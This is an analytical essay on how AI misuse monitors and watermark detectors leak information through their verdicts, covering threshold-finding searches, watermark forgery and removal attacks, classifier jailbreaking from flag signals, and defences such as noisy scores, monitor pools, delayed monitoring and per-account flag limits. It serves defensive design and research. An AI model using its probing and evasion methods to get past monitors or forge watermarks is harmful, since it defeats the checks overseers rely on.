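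*Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) describes a mail service that keeps its approved senders in a Bloom filter and treats everyone else's mail as spam. An attacker can send test messages to their own account and see which addresses get through. After a short series of tests, they may be able to predict many other addresses that the filter wrongly accepts.

In Naor and Yogev's formal test, the attacker chooses the set, makes adaptive queries and then has to name a new item that the filter wrongly accepts. The filter is resilient if the attacker's success rate is no higher than the filter's normal error rate. Naor and Yogev scramble each item with a secret key before it reaches the filter. They use a pseudorandom permutation, which gives every input a different output and looks random to anyone without the key. Each new item therefore lands in positions that look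 random to an efficient attacker, whatever the earlier answers were.

This protection needs extra memory only for the key, and Naor and Yogev used the AES cipher to build a version that was essentially as fast as an unprotected filter. *LSM Trees in Adversarial Environments* (2025) applies the same idea to the storage systems of two widely used databases, LevelDB and RocksDB.

Naor and Yogev also prove that some cryptography is unavoidable, because if one-way functions did not exist, an efficient attacker could break any Bloom filter that saves a useful amount of memory, even one that changes its random choices between queries. They also built a filter that withstands a fixed number of queries from attackers with unlimited computing power. It needs a constant number of extra bits of memory for each query it must withstand.

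Scrambling works here because a Bloom filter only has to recognise exact matches. It loses nothing when two addresses that differ by one letter have completely different scrambled forms. A misuse monitor, however, has to give a request and its rewording the same verdict. If the company scrambled the text before classifying it, every new wording would look like a random string, and the classifier could not apply anything it had learned. If the scrambling preserved similarity, the user could again learn about similar wordings from the verdict on one of them.

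A company could still use a keyed filter for the parts of its monitoring that need exact matches, such as a list of known files. But the key does not stop a user from finding false matches by guessing. With a 1% error rate, about one in a hundred new items gets a false "yes", and the user can reuse any that they find.

### A pool of monitors

The private median is easier to apply to monitors because it does not change the inputs. The streaming results suggest a design, though none of these papers tests it on misuse monitors. The company would train many monitors, each with its own random starting weights and random sample of the training data. For each request, it would count how many monitors vote to flag it, add random noise to that count, and flag the request if the result is more than half the number of monitors.

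Suppose any given input fools at most 10% of the monitors the company could build this way. With Gaussian noise of σ votes, k answers can raise the average share of the pool that misjudges the user's next input by at most √k/(2σ), because changing one seed shifts each count by at most one vote, which is hard to detect under the noise. To limit the increase to five percentage points over a million answers, σ must be 10,000 votes.

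The pool then has to be large enough that the noise rarely reverses the majority's verdict. If 85% of the monitors are right, the correct votes exceed the halfway mark by 35% of the pool. With about 86,000 monitors, that margin is three times σ, and the noise reverses about one verdict in 740. When the pool is unanimous, it reverses about one in 117,000, so ordinary users would rarely notice it.

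This calculation is much more favourable than the published proof, but it limits only the average. If an average of 15% of the monitors in the pool are wrong, more than half of them could still be wrong on up to 30% of such inputs. Hassidim and colleagues' theorem would rule this out with high probability, but it requires many more monitors.

The company could use less of the budget by making "pass" the default and counting only flags. If 1% of a million answers are flags, the square-root rule applies to 10,000 answers instead of a million, which cuts the pool to about a tenth of its size, ignoring logarithmic factors. The saving is smaller against a prober, who can cause flags much more often than ordinary users do.

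Even a perfectly private vote reveals how the typical monitor behaves. If each monitor's threshold is drawn at random between 0.4 and 0.6, the vote changes from pass to flag near 0.5. A user can find that point with the halving search, although the noise slows the last few steps. The quirks of any particular monitor stay hidden, so the user cannot collect inputs that happen to fool the copies in use.

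### Shared blind spots

The argument depends on most of the pool being right about each input. Sketches provably meet this condition, because their random signs give the right answer on average whatever the data are. Trained classifiers have no such guarantee, and monitors with different seeds may still start from the same language model and train on the same labelled conversations, including the labellers' mistakes. If the training data includes no requests in some rare dialect, all the monitors may miss such requests.

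A private vote gives no protection in that case. The user does not need adaptive queries, because one fixed input that fools most of the pool will pass almost every time. Voting can even make detection worse. If each monitor has a 40% chance of catching a certain request, a single monitor chosen at random would flag it 40% of the time, but a majority vote among 1,000 independent monitors would almost never flag it.

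To reduce shared errors, the company could use different base models, training data and labellers for each monitor, but this makes each one more expensive. Cheaper methods, such as retraining only the last layer of one classifier, leave most of the errors in common. The company can test its pool on known misuse prompts to see how often the monitors fail together, but the results are weak evidence about kinds of misuse the company has not thought of.

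### Running and replacing the pool

Running 86,000 monitors on every request would take far too much computation. Beimel and colleagues reduce this by secretly choosing a small random sample of monitors for each answer. The user does not know which monitors were chosen, so each answer reveals less about any one seed. In the example, a sample of 100 monitors with noise of about 12 votes would give nearly the same protection as the full vote.

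Beimel and colleagues also replace all the copies when the budget runs out, and the new seeds start with a full budget. The system can then run indefinitely, but frequent replacement uses more copies in total because a pool's size grows only with the square root of the number of answers it must support. The table compares the options for a million answers, using the calculation with Gaussian noise.

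| Method | Monitors to build | Monitors run per answer |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor throughout | 1 | 1 |
| A fresh monitor for every answer | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| One pool, full vote | 86,000 | 86,000 |
| One pool, secret samples | 86,000 | 100 |
| A new pool every 10,000 answers, secret samples | 860,000 | 100 |

If one prober sees fewer than about 7,300 answers across all their accounts, using a fresh monitor for each answer takes fewer monitors than using a pool. The company's total traffic doesn't affect this comparison.

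Replacing monitors also helps less than replacing Bloom filters. Naor and Yogev describe a system with two filters for the same set, which switches to the second after some number of queries. The items that the first filter wrongly accepted are then useless to the attacker, because the second filter's errors are unrelated. A new pool of monitors trained on the same data would probably share the old pool's blind spots, so an input that passed because of one of those blind spots would pass again. To catch it, the company has to train the new pool on examples of the misuse that the old one missed.

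## Watermark detectors open to public queries

AI companies also run watermark detectors that they want the public to query. A watermark is a hidden signal that a company adds to the images, sound or text from its AI systems so that people can recognise them as machine-made. The detector uses a secret key to look for this signal and, like a monitor, scores each input and compares the score with a threshold. But a journalist checking a photograph or a teacher checking an essay needs to see the verdict, and anyone who can see verdicts can also use them to probe the detector.

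In the simplest image watermark, the key is a pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel. The company adds the pattern to the image, changing each pixel too little for anyone to notice. The detector multiplies every pixel by its sign in the pattern and adds up the results. Suppose an image has a million pixels with typical values around 130, on a scale from 0 to 255. Without the watermark, the total is typically about 130,000 above or below zero. The watermark adds 1,000,000, so a threshold of 500,000 separates marked images from unmarked ones well.

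Text watermarks influence which words the model picks. In a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary at random into green and red words, and the model favours the green ones. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 words of ordinary text contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. The score is the number of standard deviations above the expected count. At a threshold of 4, the detector flags a text with 129 green words or more. (The method actually counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

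### The sensitivity attack

In the late 1990s, some people proposed building watermark detectors into DVD recorders so that the recorders would refuse to copy marked films. Owners could have queried their own recorders as often as they liked. Cox, Linnartz, Kalker and others showed that a person can use a detector's yes-or-no answers alone to work out how to alter an image so that the detector changes its answer. Linnartz and van Dijk studied this method in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images* (1998), and *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) proved that one of Kalker's algorithms converges.

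The attack works because the detector's answers near the threshold reveal the key. If an image scores very close to the threshold, a small change to one pixel can change the answer, and the direction of the change needed depends on that pixel's sign in the pattern. A random pattern of a million signs holds a million bits, so by the counting rule an attacker needs about a million yes-or-no answers to learn all of it. An attacker can easily make that many queries on a machine they own. For many kinds of detector, the known attacks need a number of queries proportional to the number of pixels, so no attack could learn the whole pattern with far fewer.

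Keeping the watermarking method secret as well gives limited protection. In the Break Our Watermarking System contest, entrants had three months to defeat a watermark, using three marked images and online access to a detector but no description of the method. Craver, Atakli and Yu defeated it in the first phase with the highest average image quality of any entrant. *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* (2007) describes how they did so and how an attacker can work out a detector's algorithm from its answers.

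### Random verdicts near the threshold

The electronics company Philips applied for a patent on a defence in May 1998. In *Device for optically scanning a record carrier* (the title belongs to a different invention), the inventors Linnartz, Maes and colleagues (1998) proposed random verdicts for scores just below the threshold. This adds false alarms rather than missed watermarks, because scores below the threshold would otherwise count as unwatermarked.

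In the first version, the detector has an even chance of answering "yes" anywhere in the zone. According to the patent, this makes the zone's upper edge easy to find. The improved version raises the chance of a "yes" smoothly from 0 at the bottom of the zone to 1 at the top, along a raised cosine curve. The detector also derives its random numbers from the image, so the same image always gets the same answer. Zheng and colleagues' 2019 boundary layer uses the same two ideas.

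The inventors report that the raised cosine worked best but do not explain why. One reason is that every answer in the zone then carries the same amount of statistical information about the score. With a straight line, answers near the edges would reveal much more than those in the middle. For a zone of width D, the typical error of an estimate based on m answers is at least about D/(π√m). Locating a score to within 1% of the zone's width therefore takes about 1,000 answers, and 0.1% takes about 100,000. With a sharp threshold, the halving search reaches the same precisions in seven and ten answers.

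This delay did not make the detectors safe. El Choubassi and Moulin (2007) reported a successful attack in *Sensitivity Analysis Attacks Against Randomized Detectors*. In a later paper, *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, they calculated how much a detector gains from a slightly less accurate scoring formula that reveals less. In their image example, the best formula keeps the error rate below e^(−0.00699n) for n image samples. Using a formula that lowers 0.00699 to 0.00658 cuts the attacker's information per measurement by 87%. For 1,000 samples, the limit on the error rate rises from 0.09% to 0.14%, while the attacker needs about eight times as many measurements. This tradeoff favors the defender, but an attacker with unlimited access can still estimate the watermark as precisely as they like.

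Other designs gave the boundary a jagged, fractal shape so that one small stretch would reveal little about the rest. But a user can get past small irregularities by taking larger steps, and large irregularities would make the detector misclassify ordinary images. Researchers also built a second detector to monitor the queries. It checked for many inputs close to the boundary, or for a search along a single line, and in tests it detected attacks after very few queries.

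### Pang and colleagues' noisy score

Detectors for AI-written text revived the problem. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, studied a public detection service that shows its score. An attacker who used the score to choose words could forge a green-list watermark on LLaMA-2-7B 98% of the time. This took about three queries per word, or 590 for a 200-word text.

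Their defence borrows from differential privacy and works as follows.

1. The service calculates the text's true score.
2. It calculates Δ, the largest change in the score that replacing one word could cause.
3. It feeds the whole text and a second secret key into a pseudorandom function, which produces a seed.
4. It uses the seed to draw Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to σΔ, where σ sets the strength of the protection.
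5. It adds the noise to the score.

For the green-list watermark, Δ = (h + 1)/√(γ(1 − γ)l), where l is the length of the text, γ is the green share of the vocabulary and h is the number of preceding words that determine each word's colour. Replacing one word can change its colour and those of the next h words, so the green count changes by at most h + 1. Dividing by the square root converts this change into standard deviations. With h = 1, γ = 0.5 and 200 words, Δ is 0.28. Pang and colleagues chose σ = 4, so if the noise has a standard deviation of exactly σΔ, that standard deviation is about 1.13.

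The seed prevents a user from averaging away the noise by sending the same text repeatedly. The Philips patent prevented such averaging with an ordinary function of the image, such as the sum of its pixel values, which anyone who knew the design could calculate. Pang and colleagues' function needs a key, so the noise stays hidden even from someone who knows how the service works.

With noise four times as large as Δ, a user who compares two texts that differ by one word can tell which has the higher true score at most 57% of the time. But the user can make the same replacement in many slightly different texts, each with its own noise, and about 87 such comparisons raise the figure to 95%. The defence therefore slows the forgery by a constant factor, as the boundary layer does. If every step needed 87 times as many queries, the total would rise from 590 to about 51,000.

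In the experiment, the noise reduced the success rate of forgeries from 98% to 0% for the green-list watermark on LLaMA-2-7B. For the other watermarks and a second model, the rate fell from at least 85% to around 20% or less. However, the attacker used the same procedure as before, without averaging over similar texts. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also replace several words at once, which shifts the score by more than Δ, although this would take many more queries. No later study seems to have tested the noise against an attacker who adapts to it.

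The noise lowered the detector's accuracy for honest users only slightly, from 98.2% to 97.2%. Accuracy here combines missed watermarks with false alarms, and a false alarm can mean a wrongful accusation. In the 200-word example, noise of 1.13 raises the false positive rate at a threshold of 4 from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 250. Restoring the old rate would take a threshold of about 6, slightly above the 5.98 scored by one of Pang and colleagues' watermarked examples.

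The privacy guarantee covers only the effect of one word. It does not cover the key, because a watermarked text has to score high with the right key and near zero with a wrong one.

The noise was less effective against removal than against forgery. An attacker who gets useless answers chooses words almost at random, and random changes still weaken a watermark. Forgery requires the right words, so useless answers hinder it much more.

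### Verdicts instead of scores

A service can also show less. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much each level of access helps an attacker. They tested two versions each of the green-list watermark and another common type, using 1,000 texts for removal and 1,000 for forgery. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates across the four watermarks.

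| What the attacker sees | Removal by rephrasing | Removal by editing 10% of words | Forgery by rephrasing | Forgery by editing 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–95% | 2–34% | 0–0.4% | 0.1–0.2% |
| Yes or no | 81–99% | 2–40% | 0.3–1.1% | 0.1–0.5% |
| A score for every word | 99.5–100% | 16–99% | 6–79% | 1–56% |

Forging a watermark is practical if the detector returns a score for every word, but success is close to chance if it returns only a yes-or-no verdict. An overall score is nearly as dangerous as per-word scores, because a user can estimate a word's score by removing the word and seeing how the total changes. An attacker trying to remove a watermark can use the yes-or-no verdict mainly to learn when to stop editing, which avoids some unnecessary changes to the text.

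The result for plain verdicts is reassuring, but verdicts could reveal more than it shows, because the attackers used them only to decide when to stop. The sensitivity attack used them to learn the key. *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (2025) reports that limited queries are enough to train an approximate copy of a text detector, although the copy was an unreliable guide for some attacks. Learning a whole green-list key would take a very large number of queries, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 the key assigns colours to about a billion pairs of neighbouring words. But the score of a single 200-word text depends on only about 200 of those pairs.

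Milis and colleagues also propose splitting the key. The model uses one key for a random half of the words and a second key for the rest, and the company publishes a detector for the first key only. In unaltered text, the two halves of the signal are about equally strong. An attacker guided by the public detector changes mainly the public half, so the company can detect tampering from the difference in strength. It calculates how often randomly swapping the two scores for each word would produce a difference this large.

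Attackers who knew about this test and had scores for every word made forgeries by editing a fifth of the words. Almost all of these forgeries fooled the public detector, and 29 to 45% got past the private check. The split key therefore lets the company disown many forgeries later, but a member of the public who checks one usually still gets the wrong answer.

### Who may query SynthID

Google has gradually opened the detector for its SynthID watermark. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes the image version, in which an encoder adds the mark to a finished image and a matching decoder looks for it. The paper treats the range of possible attacks as a central design problem. The problems it describes in running the detector at internet scale include deciding what counts as a positive result and when the detector should decline to answer.

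Google first restricted its detection portal to selected testers. Google's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* required applicants to be active journalists or verification professionals and to use a corporate email address. The form cited SynthID's security as a reason for its account rules. Google then let everyone check images in its Gemini app, and later video and audio. InfoQ (2026) reported in May that organisations could register for early access to a programming interface.

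In October, Google opened the portal to anyone who signs in, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. It detects watermarks in images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, but does not check text. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the terms set daily limits and ban bulk checks by software. Google deletes each upload after the check but keeps a fingerprint of it for 24 hours, which could help it notice repeated queries. People make about a million verification requests a day across Google's products.

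For an image, the portal answers only "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected". For video and audio, it also marks the segments that carry the signal, so each answer can reveal several bits of information. The Gemini app can also answer that the result is unclear. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* gives two common reasons for this: the image has too little detail to hold a watermark, or the AI edit was too small. An "unclear" result is better for a journalist than a guess. But if the app gave this answer whenever a score was close to the threshold, a prober could use it to locate the threshold.

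The help page limits each account to about ten image checks in any 24 hours. Each check has three possible answers, so ten checks reveal at most 16 bits a day. At that rate, one account would need at least 170 years to learn a pattern of a million random signs, while a thousand accounts would need about two months. SynthID's decoder is not a simple sum over pixels, so these figures only indicate the scale.

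### Public checks and the life of the key

Milis and colleagues argue for public detectors because anyone could then check a text for free, without an agreement with the company that produced it. Nobody tampers with most machine-made material before it circulates, so even an easily removed watermark identifies it. European law also requires marking methods to work across systems as far as technically feasible. Keeping a detector secret does little to prevent removal, since rephrasing a text without access to the detector succeeded in 70 to 95% of their tests.

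The main argument for secrecy is the risk of forgery. Someone who can forge a watermark can make a genuine photograph look machine-made, or blame a company for a text it never produced. A leaked key is also hard to replace. By May 2026, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos. A new key would protect only later material. The detector would have to keep accepting the old key to recognise earlier material, so it would also accept forgeries made with that key.

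On present evidence, plain verdicts with a query limit for each account are a reasonable compromise, but public scores are not. The case for plain verdicts would be stronger if someone had tested them against patient attackers trying to learn the key.

A monitor is harder to protect than a watermark detector. Forging a watermark requires knowledge of a random key, which noise and limits can protect for a long time. Getting one harmful request past a monitor is more like removing a watermark, because the user only has to leave the flagged region, and many different changes may achieve that. But a company has less reason to show a monitor's verdicts, since most users don't need to know how it judged their requests.

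## Anthropic's invisible safeguard of June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to hide a monitor's verdicts completely and reversed the decision within about two days. On 9 June the company had released Claude Fable 5, a large language model with the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. Anthropic considered Fable 5 suitable for the public because it had extra safeguards.

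The launch announcement listed three restricted topics: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). If a classifier detected one of them, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was notified. This is called fallback. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

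The announcement left out a fourth topic, frontier AI development, which includes designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. This topic appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document of safety tests. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the launch, quotes the original passage in full. Fable would still answer requests on this topic, but less well, and the safeguard "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic named three possible methods: changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations with "steering vectors", and fine-tuning a small number of parameters.

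Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It could affect a much larger share of those organisations' own traffic. If 0.1% of organisations sent all the affected requests, and each had an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would weaken about 30% of the answers they received. The share would be lower if they sent more traffic than average.

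Researchers began to protest within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports the criticism and the company's decision to make the safeguard visible. Anthropic kept the restriction, but on 11 June it revised its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the revised card, requests about frontier AI development fall back to an Opus model like other restricted requests, and a changelog records that the earlier safeguard worked differently.

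### Why a hidden safeguard can be narrower

Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduces Anthropic's explanation. The company said that visible safeguards "can be probed", so they have to be robust, which takes time. It said that it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner. But it called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

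The first part of the argument is sound. Suppose a monitor scores requests by how much they would help a rival developer, and most harmful requests score above 0.8. The company can set the threshold near 0.8 if users cannot find it. But if users can see the monitor's verdicts, some will find the threshold after about 20 of them and reword their requests to score just below it. To catch the reworded requests, the company might lower the threshold to 0.6, and every honest request that scores between 0.6 and 0.8 would then become a false positive.

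The essay on silent safeguards makes a similar case for secrecy. Many automated attacks improve a prompt step by step, using the model's reaction to each attempt. The UK AI Security Institute had recently published an attack of this kind that relied only on whether Anthropic's classifiers flagged a prompt. Such a program can detect a notice much more easily than it can judge whether an answer is slightly worse.

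The essay's author asks why, in that case, Anthropic did not also hide its verdicts on cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous. The company's explanation suggests that it had less time to prepare a safeguard for the new topic. It had run classifiers for some of the older topics on earlier models, but it had no robust classifier for the new one and wanted to release Fable 5 quickly.

The visible replacement had to be broader. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. In the revised card, Anthropic explains that it put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and would improve precision later. The revised passage gives no estimate of how much traffic the new version affects.

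### What a weaker answer reveals

Hiding the notice does not completely hide the verdict, because the verdict still affects the answer. Anthropic did not publish how much the safeguard reduced performance, but suppose Fable solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time at full strength and 40% when weakened. One good answer is then weak evidence that the monitor let the request through. The user gets a noisy signal of the verdict, as in randomized response.

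The table compares three sizes of gap. It assumes that the user can tell a good answer from a bad one, that the model's answers to a repeated request vary independently, and that the monitor gives the same verdict each time.

| Good answers at full strength and when weakened | Most information per answer | Answers needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.53 bits | 5 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.029 bits | about 130 |
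| 52% and 48% | 0.0012 bits | about 3,400 |

A visible notice gives the same information in one answer. By the corrected form of Kaneko and Baldwin's bound, the search that finds a threshold to 20 bits would need at least about 650 answers with the middle gap, instead of 19. The company can lengthen the delay by making the weakened answers almost as good as the normal ones, but then the safeguard withholds almost nothing.

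A large AI developer could easily afford the answers. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens at launch, so 130 answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost about $65, and 3,400 would cost $1,700. Judging the answers is harder. A program can measure whether code runs faster, but the value of research advice may not be clear for months. One commenter on the essay doubted that someone who had never seen Fable's full-strength work on AI research could easily recognise the weakened form. Published benchmark scores make this easier, because they show how well the full model should do.

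Another commenter considered a model that gives an excellent answer 10% of the time at full strength and never when weakened. A single excellent answer then proves that the monitor let the request through. One ordinary answer proves little, because the full model also gives them most of the time, and the chance of it giving only ordinary answers doesn't fall below 1% until there have been 44 in a row. Hiding the verdict therefore conceals failed attempts better than successful ones, which helps more against a program that has to learn from its failures than against a user who needs only one good answer.

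One user's experience suggests that a single weaker answer can easily go unnoticed. After the reversal, Fable passed a request to Opus 4.8 while the user was checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The user wrote that Opus's work was good and that they would not have known about the switch without the notice. Because the fallback was to another capable model, this is only indirect evidence about the original safeguard.

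A critic in the same discussion argued that hidden restrictions work mainly against ordinary people, because a state or a large company can study the patterns. The figures above partly support this. A student who gets one disappointing answer cannot tell whether a restriction caused it, while a well-funded laboratory can run thousands of comparisons to find out. But thousands of suspicious requests may attract Anthropic's attention.

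### Doubt about every bad answer

Critics of the original policy objected to both the restriction and its secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would increase its power by using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Making the safeguard visible does not address this complaint. Willison welcomed the reversal but thought dropping the whole category would be much better.

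The complaint about secrecy was that users could not tell a failure from a restriction. The chance that a bad answer is a restricted one depends heavily on the user. At the 60% and 40% rates, it is only about 0.05% if the safeguard weakens 0.03% of the user's requests, but 39% if it weakens 30% of them. Researchers near the edge of the restricted topic did not know which case applied to them. The essayist had spoken to many friends who worked on AI safety, and almost none could determine whether their research would trigger the safeguard. They were therefore very reluctant to use Fable, including those the safeguard might never have flagged.

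A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* raised the related problem that outside evaluators could no longer verify Anthropic's published benchmark scores. Suppose a model normally solves 60% of the tasks in a test, but a hidden safeguard weakens its answers on half of the tasks, and it solves only 40% of those. The evaluator measures 50% and cannot tell whether the model is worse than the company reported or the safeguard interfered. If the evaluator can see when the safeguard intervenes, they can count the affected tasks and report them separately.

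Secrecy also prevents users from reporting mistakes. According to the essay, complaints about earlier classifiers helped Anthropic make them more precise. With a hidden safeguard, the company would have to find false positives itself, and outsiders would not notice if it gradually restricted more topics.

The restriction itself had defenders. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to want others to build frontier models with Fable, even if some were commercial, but it calls the secrecy a serious mistake. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that a technical safeguard would also restrain people willing to break those terms. Anthropic did not keep the policy entirely secret, but the safeguard would have been hard to discover because the model would still have been trying to help.

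The best argument for the hidden version is that it probably restricted fewer honest users than the visible one that replaced it. But counting false positives leaves out the people who received full-strength answers and could not rely on them. For anyone working close to the restricted topic, this doubt may have been the greater harm.

### What to tell users

A company can publish which topics it restricts and what happens to flagged requests without revealing the decision boundary, so by Kerckhoffs's principle it loses little secrecy. Anthropic included both in the system card but not in the launch announcement, where it promised a notice whenever a fallback occurred. Someone who read only the announcement would have concluded that Fable had no hidden restrictions.

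Giving a reason with each verdict reveals more than the verdict alone. In the revised system, Anthropic's apps show the user which model answered, while the developer API blocks a flagged request by default and returns the refusal category. If each of the four topics has its own category, a response has five possible outcomes, including a pass, and can reveal up to 2.3 bits of information instead of one. The category helps an honest developer work out what went wrong, but it also lets a prober study the classifiers separately.

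The essay reproduces a text that Fable generated about the policy, which includes proposals for two intermediate options: independent audits of what the safeguard targets and notices for verified users. An auditor could check a sample of verdicts and publish the false positive rate without revealing which requests the monitor had flagged. Notices would help verified researchers judge their results without informing anonymous accounts. But the company would have to decide who counts as legitimate, which is difficult when it competes with some of the applicants.

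### What visible safeguards cost later

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. The two again share weights but have different safeguards, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the visible safeguards reduce performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these models reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and scientific tasks, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The 5.1-point gap is about two standard errors, so chance could explain part of it. In the previous pair, Mythos 5 also scored higher than Fable 5, at 45% compared with 42%.

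Safeguards could plausibly cause such a gap, because the tasks include computational biology and work on the performance of AI chips. If the classifiers simply blocked some attempts, blocking 8% of them, equivalent to five or six of the 66 tasks, would be enough. If the attempts went to Claude Opus 5 instead, which scored 52.3%, about 60% of them would have to fall back. This is a very high share for ordinary technical work, so blocking or chance seems a more likely explanation. (Both calculations assume that the flagged tasks are of average difficulty.)

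Based on the same scores, fallback harms honest users less than refusal does. If the monitor wrongly flags an average task that Mythos 5.1 would solve 61% of the time, refusal reduces the chance of success to zero, while fallback to Opus 5 reduces it by only about nine percentage points.

In cybersecurity, though, users lose nearly all of Fable 5.1's advantage. The classifiers fired consistently throughout Anthropic's tests of cyber capabilities, and the model performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the safeguards now block far less defensive coding than they did for Fable 5, but more than Opus 5's safeguards do. The company chose "a wider safety margin" because Fable 5.1 was more capable, and accepted that it would block some harmless requests, which the hidden safeguard was meant to avoid.

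The margin seems to have helped against probing. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker could make 400 calls to the model, see when the safeguards blocked it, and go back to try another approach. Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. The testing firm Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. The testers got an exploit in four sessions, but a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Seeing when requests were blocked did not make these safeguards easy to defeat, although the tests cannot show how narrower safeguards would have performed.

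Fallback can also make the system less safe, because the older model may behave worse. Anthropic ran about 720 simulated investigations of Fable 5.1 with fallback on and found minor regressions on several measures of behaviour. The replacement models were less well aligned, but also less able to help with serious misuse.

### Verdicts that come after the answer

A company can hide a monitor's verdict without weakening the answer if the monitor judges the conversation afterwards. In its May 2025 report on safeguards, Anthropic listed offline monitoring separately from real-time classifiers. In October 2026, it described self-assessment, a method that judges a conversation after the answer and returns nothing to the user immediately. Self-assessment caught 78% of flagged conversations and 94% of high-priority ones at a false positive rate of 1%.

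When a monitor delays acting on its verdict, the user receives the same reply whatever the verdict is, so comparing replies doesn't reveal it. Honest users get the model's full ability, and outside evaluators can trust their scores. Anthropic's invisible safeguard had none of these advantages because it acted on the verdict immediately.

A false positive also does less harm if the company checks it before acting. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations are misuse, and the monitor flags 780 of them along with 9,990 harmless conversations. Only about 7% of its flags are then correct. Blocking every flagged conversation would inconvenience nearly 10,000 people. A delayed system can instead send flagged conversations to a slower classifier or to human reviewers, who have time to look at the rest of the conversation.

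The main drawback of delayed monitoring is that the user already has the answer by the time the monitor acts. If one reply contains the missing step for a weapon, the user still has that step after the account is banned the next day. Delayed monitoring is better suited to misuse that builds up over many requests. Distillation takes a large number of answers, so stopping it early still prevents most of the copying. Developing a frontier model takes months, and a single answer rarely matters much to it. A delayed monitor might therefore have suited the purpose of the June safeguard better, at least against organisations that could not easily open new accounts.

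If the company eventually acts, delay only postpones the leakage. A warning that identifies one conversation out of 1,000 can reveal about ten bits of information. A ban that could come on any of 30 days, or not at all, has 31 possible outcomes and reveals less than five bits, even if the user has sent thousands of requests. If the company issues all its bans at the end of the month, a user learns at most one bit per account, but someone misusing the model may keep getting answers for up to a month before losing access.

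## A limit on the number of flags per account

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, published in February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute showed that flagged-or-not answers alone can be enough to defeat leading classifiers, but that finding a working attack this way sets off many flags. A company can therefore close an account once it has collected a fixed number of flags. This rule adds no noise to the verdicts and needs only a counter for each account. But it also closes the accounts of honest users whose requests the monitor flags by mistake too often.

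### Counting transcripts with few flags

Suppose the company closes an account at its B-th flag, and a user sends up to k queries. Without the limit there are 2^k possible transcripts, so by the counting rule the answers can leak k bits. With the limit, no transcript contains more than B flags. The positions of the flags describe the whole transcript, so the number of transcripts is the number of ways to choose at most B positions out of k:

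C(k,0) + C(k,1) + … + C(k,B),

where C(k,i) is the number of ways to choose exactly i positions.

To simplify the sum, multiply each term C(k,i) by (B/k)^i. None of these factors is smaller than (B/k)^B, so the new sum is at least (B/k)^B times the old one. By the binomial theorem, the new sum is also at most (1 + B/k)^k, which is less than e^B. The number of transcripts is therefore at most (ek/B)^B, and the leakage is at most

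B log2(ek/B) bits.

For 10,000 queries and a limit of ten flags, this comes to about 114 bits instead of 10,000. A hundred times as many queries would raise it only to about 181 bits. Blum and Hardt's count for the Ladder works the same way, with improvements in the score in place of flags.

Even less leaks if the company hides the individual flags, because the user then learns only when the account closed or that it stayed open. With 10,000 queries, that is about 13 bits of information.

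### What ten flags protect

The limit works well against copying a complex monitor. Copying the flat boundary from the earlier example, which takes 20,000 bits to describe, would require at least 176 accounts if each leaked 114 bits. The table shows how the limit affects the other aims. The third column uses the earlier example of a user who can produce an input with any score, and assumes that the user is willing to lose the account.

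| Flags before closure | Most bits from 10,000 answers | Answers needed to find a threshold to 20 bits | Chance that blind tries succeed, if one in 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1,048,575 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 27 | 1,448 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 39 | 185 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 114 | 21 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 809 | 20 | 9.5% |
| No limit | 10,000 | 20 | almost 100% |

The threshold search is the same as an old puzzle in which someone with a few eggs has to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, they have to try every floor from the bottom up, but with ten they need only one more drop than someone with an unlimited supply. A flag limit therefore does little to protect a single threshold unless the limit is one or two flags, which would be far too strict for honest users.

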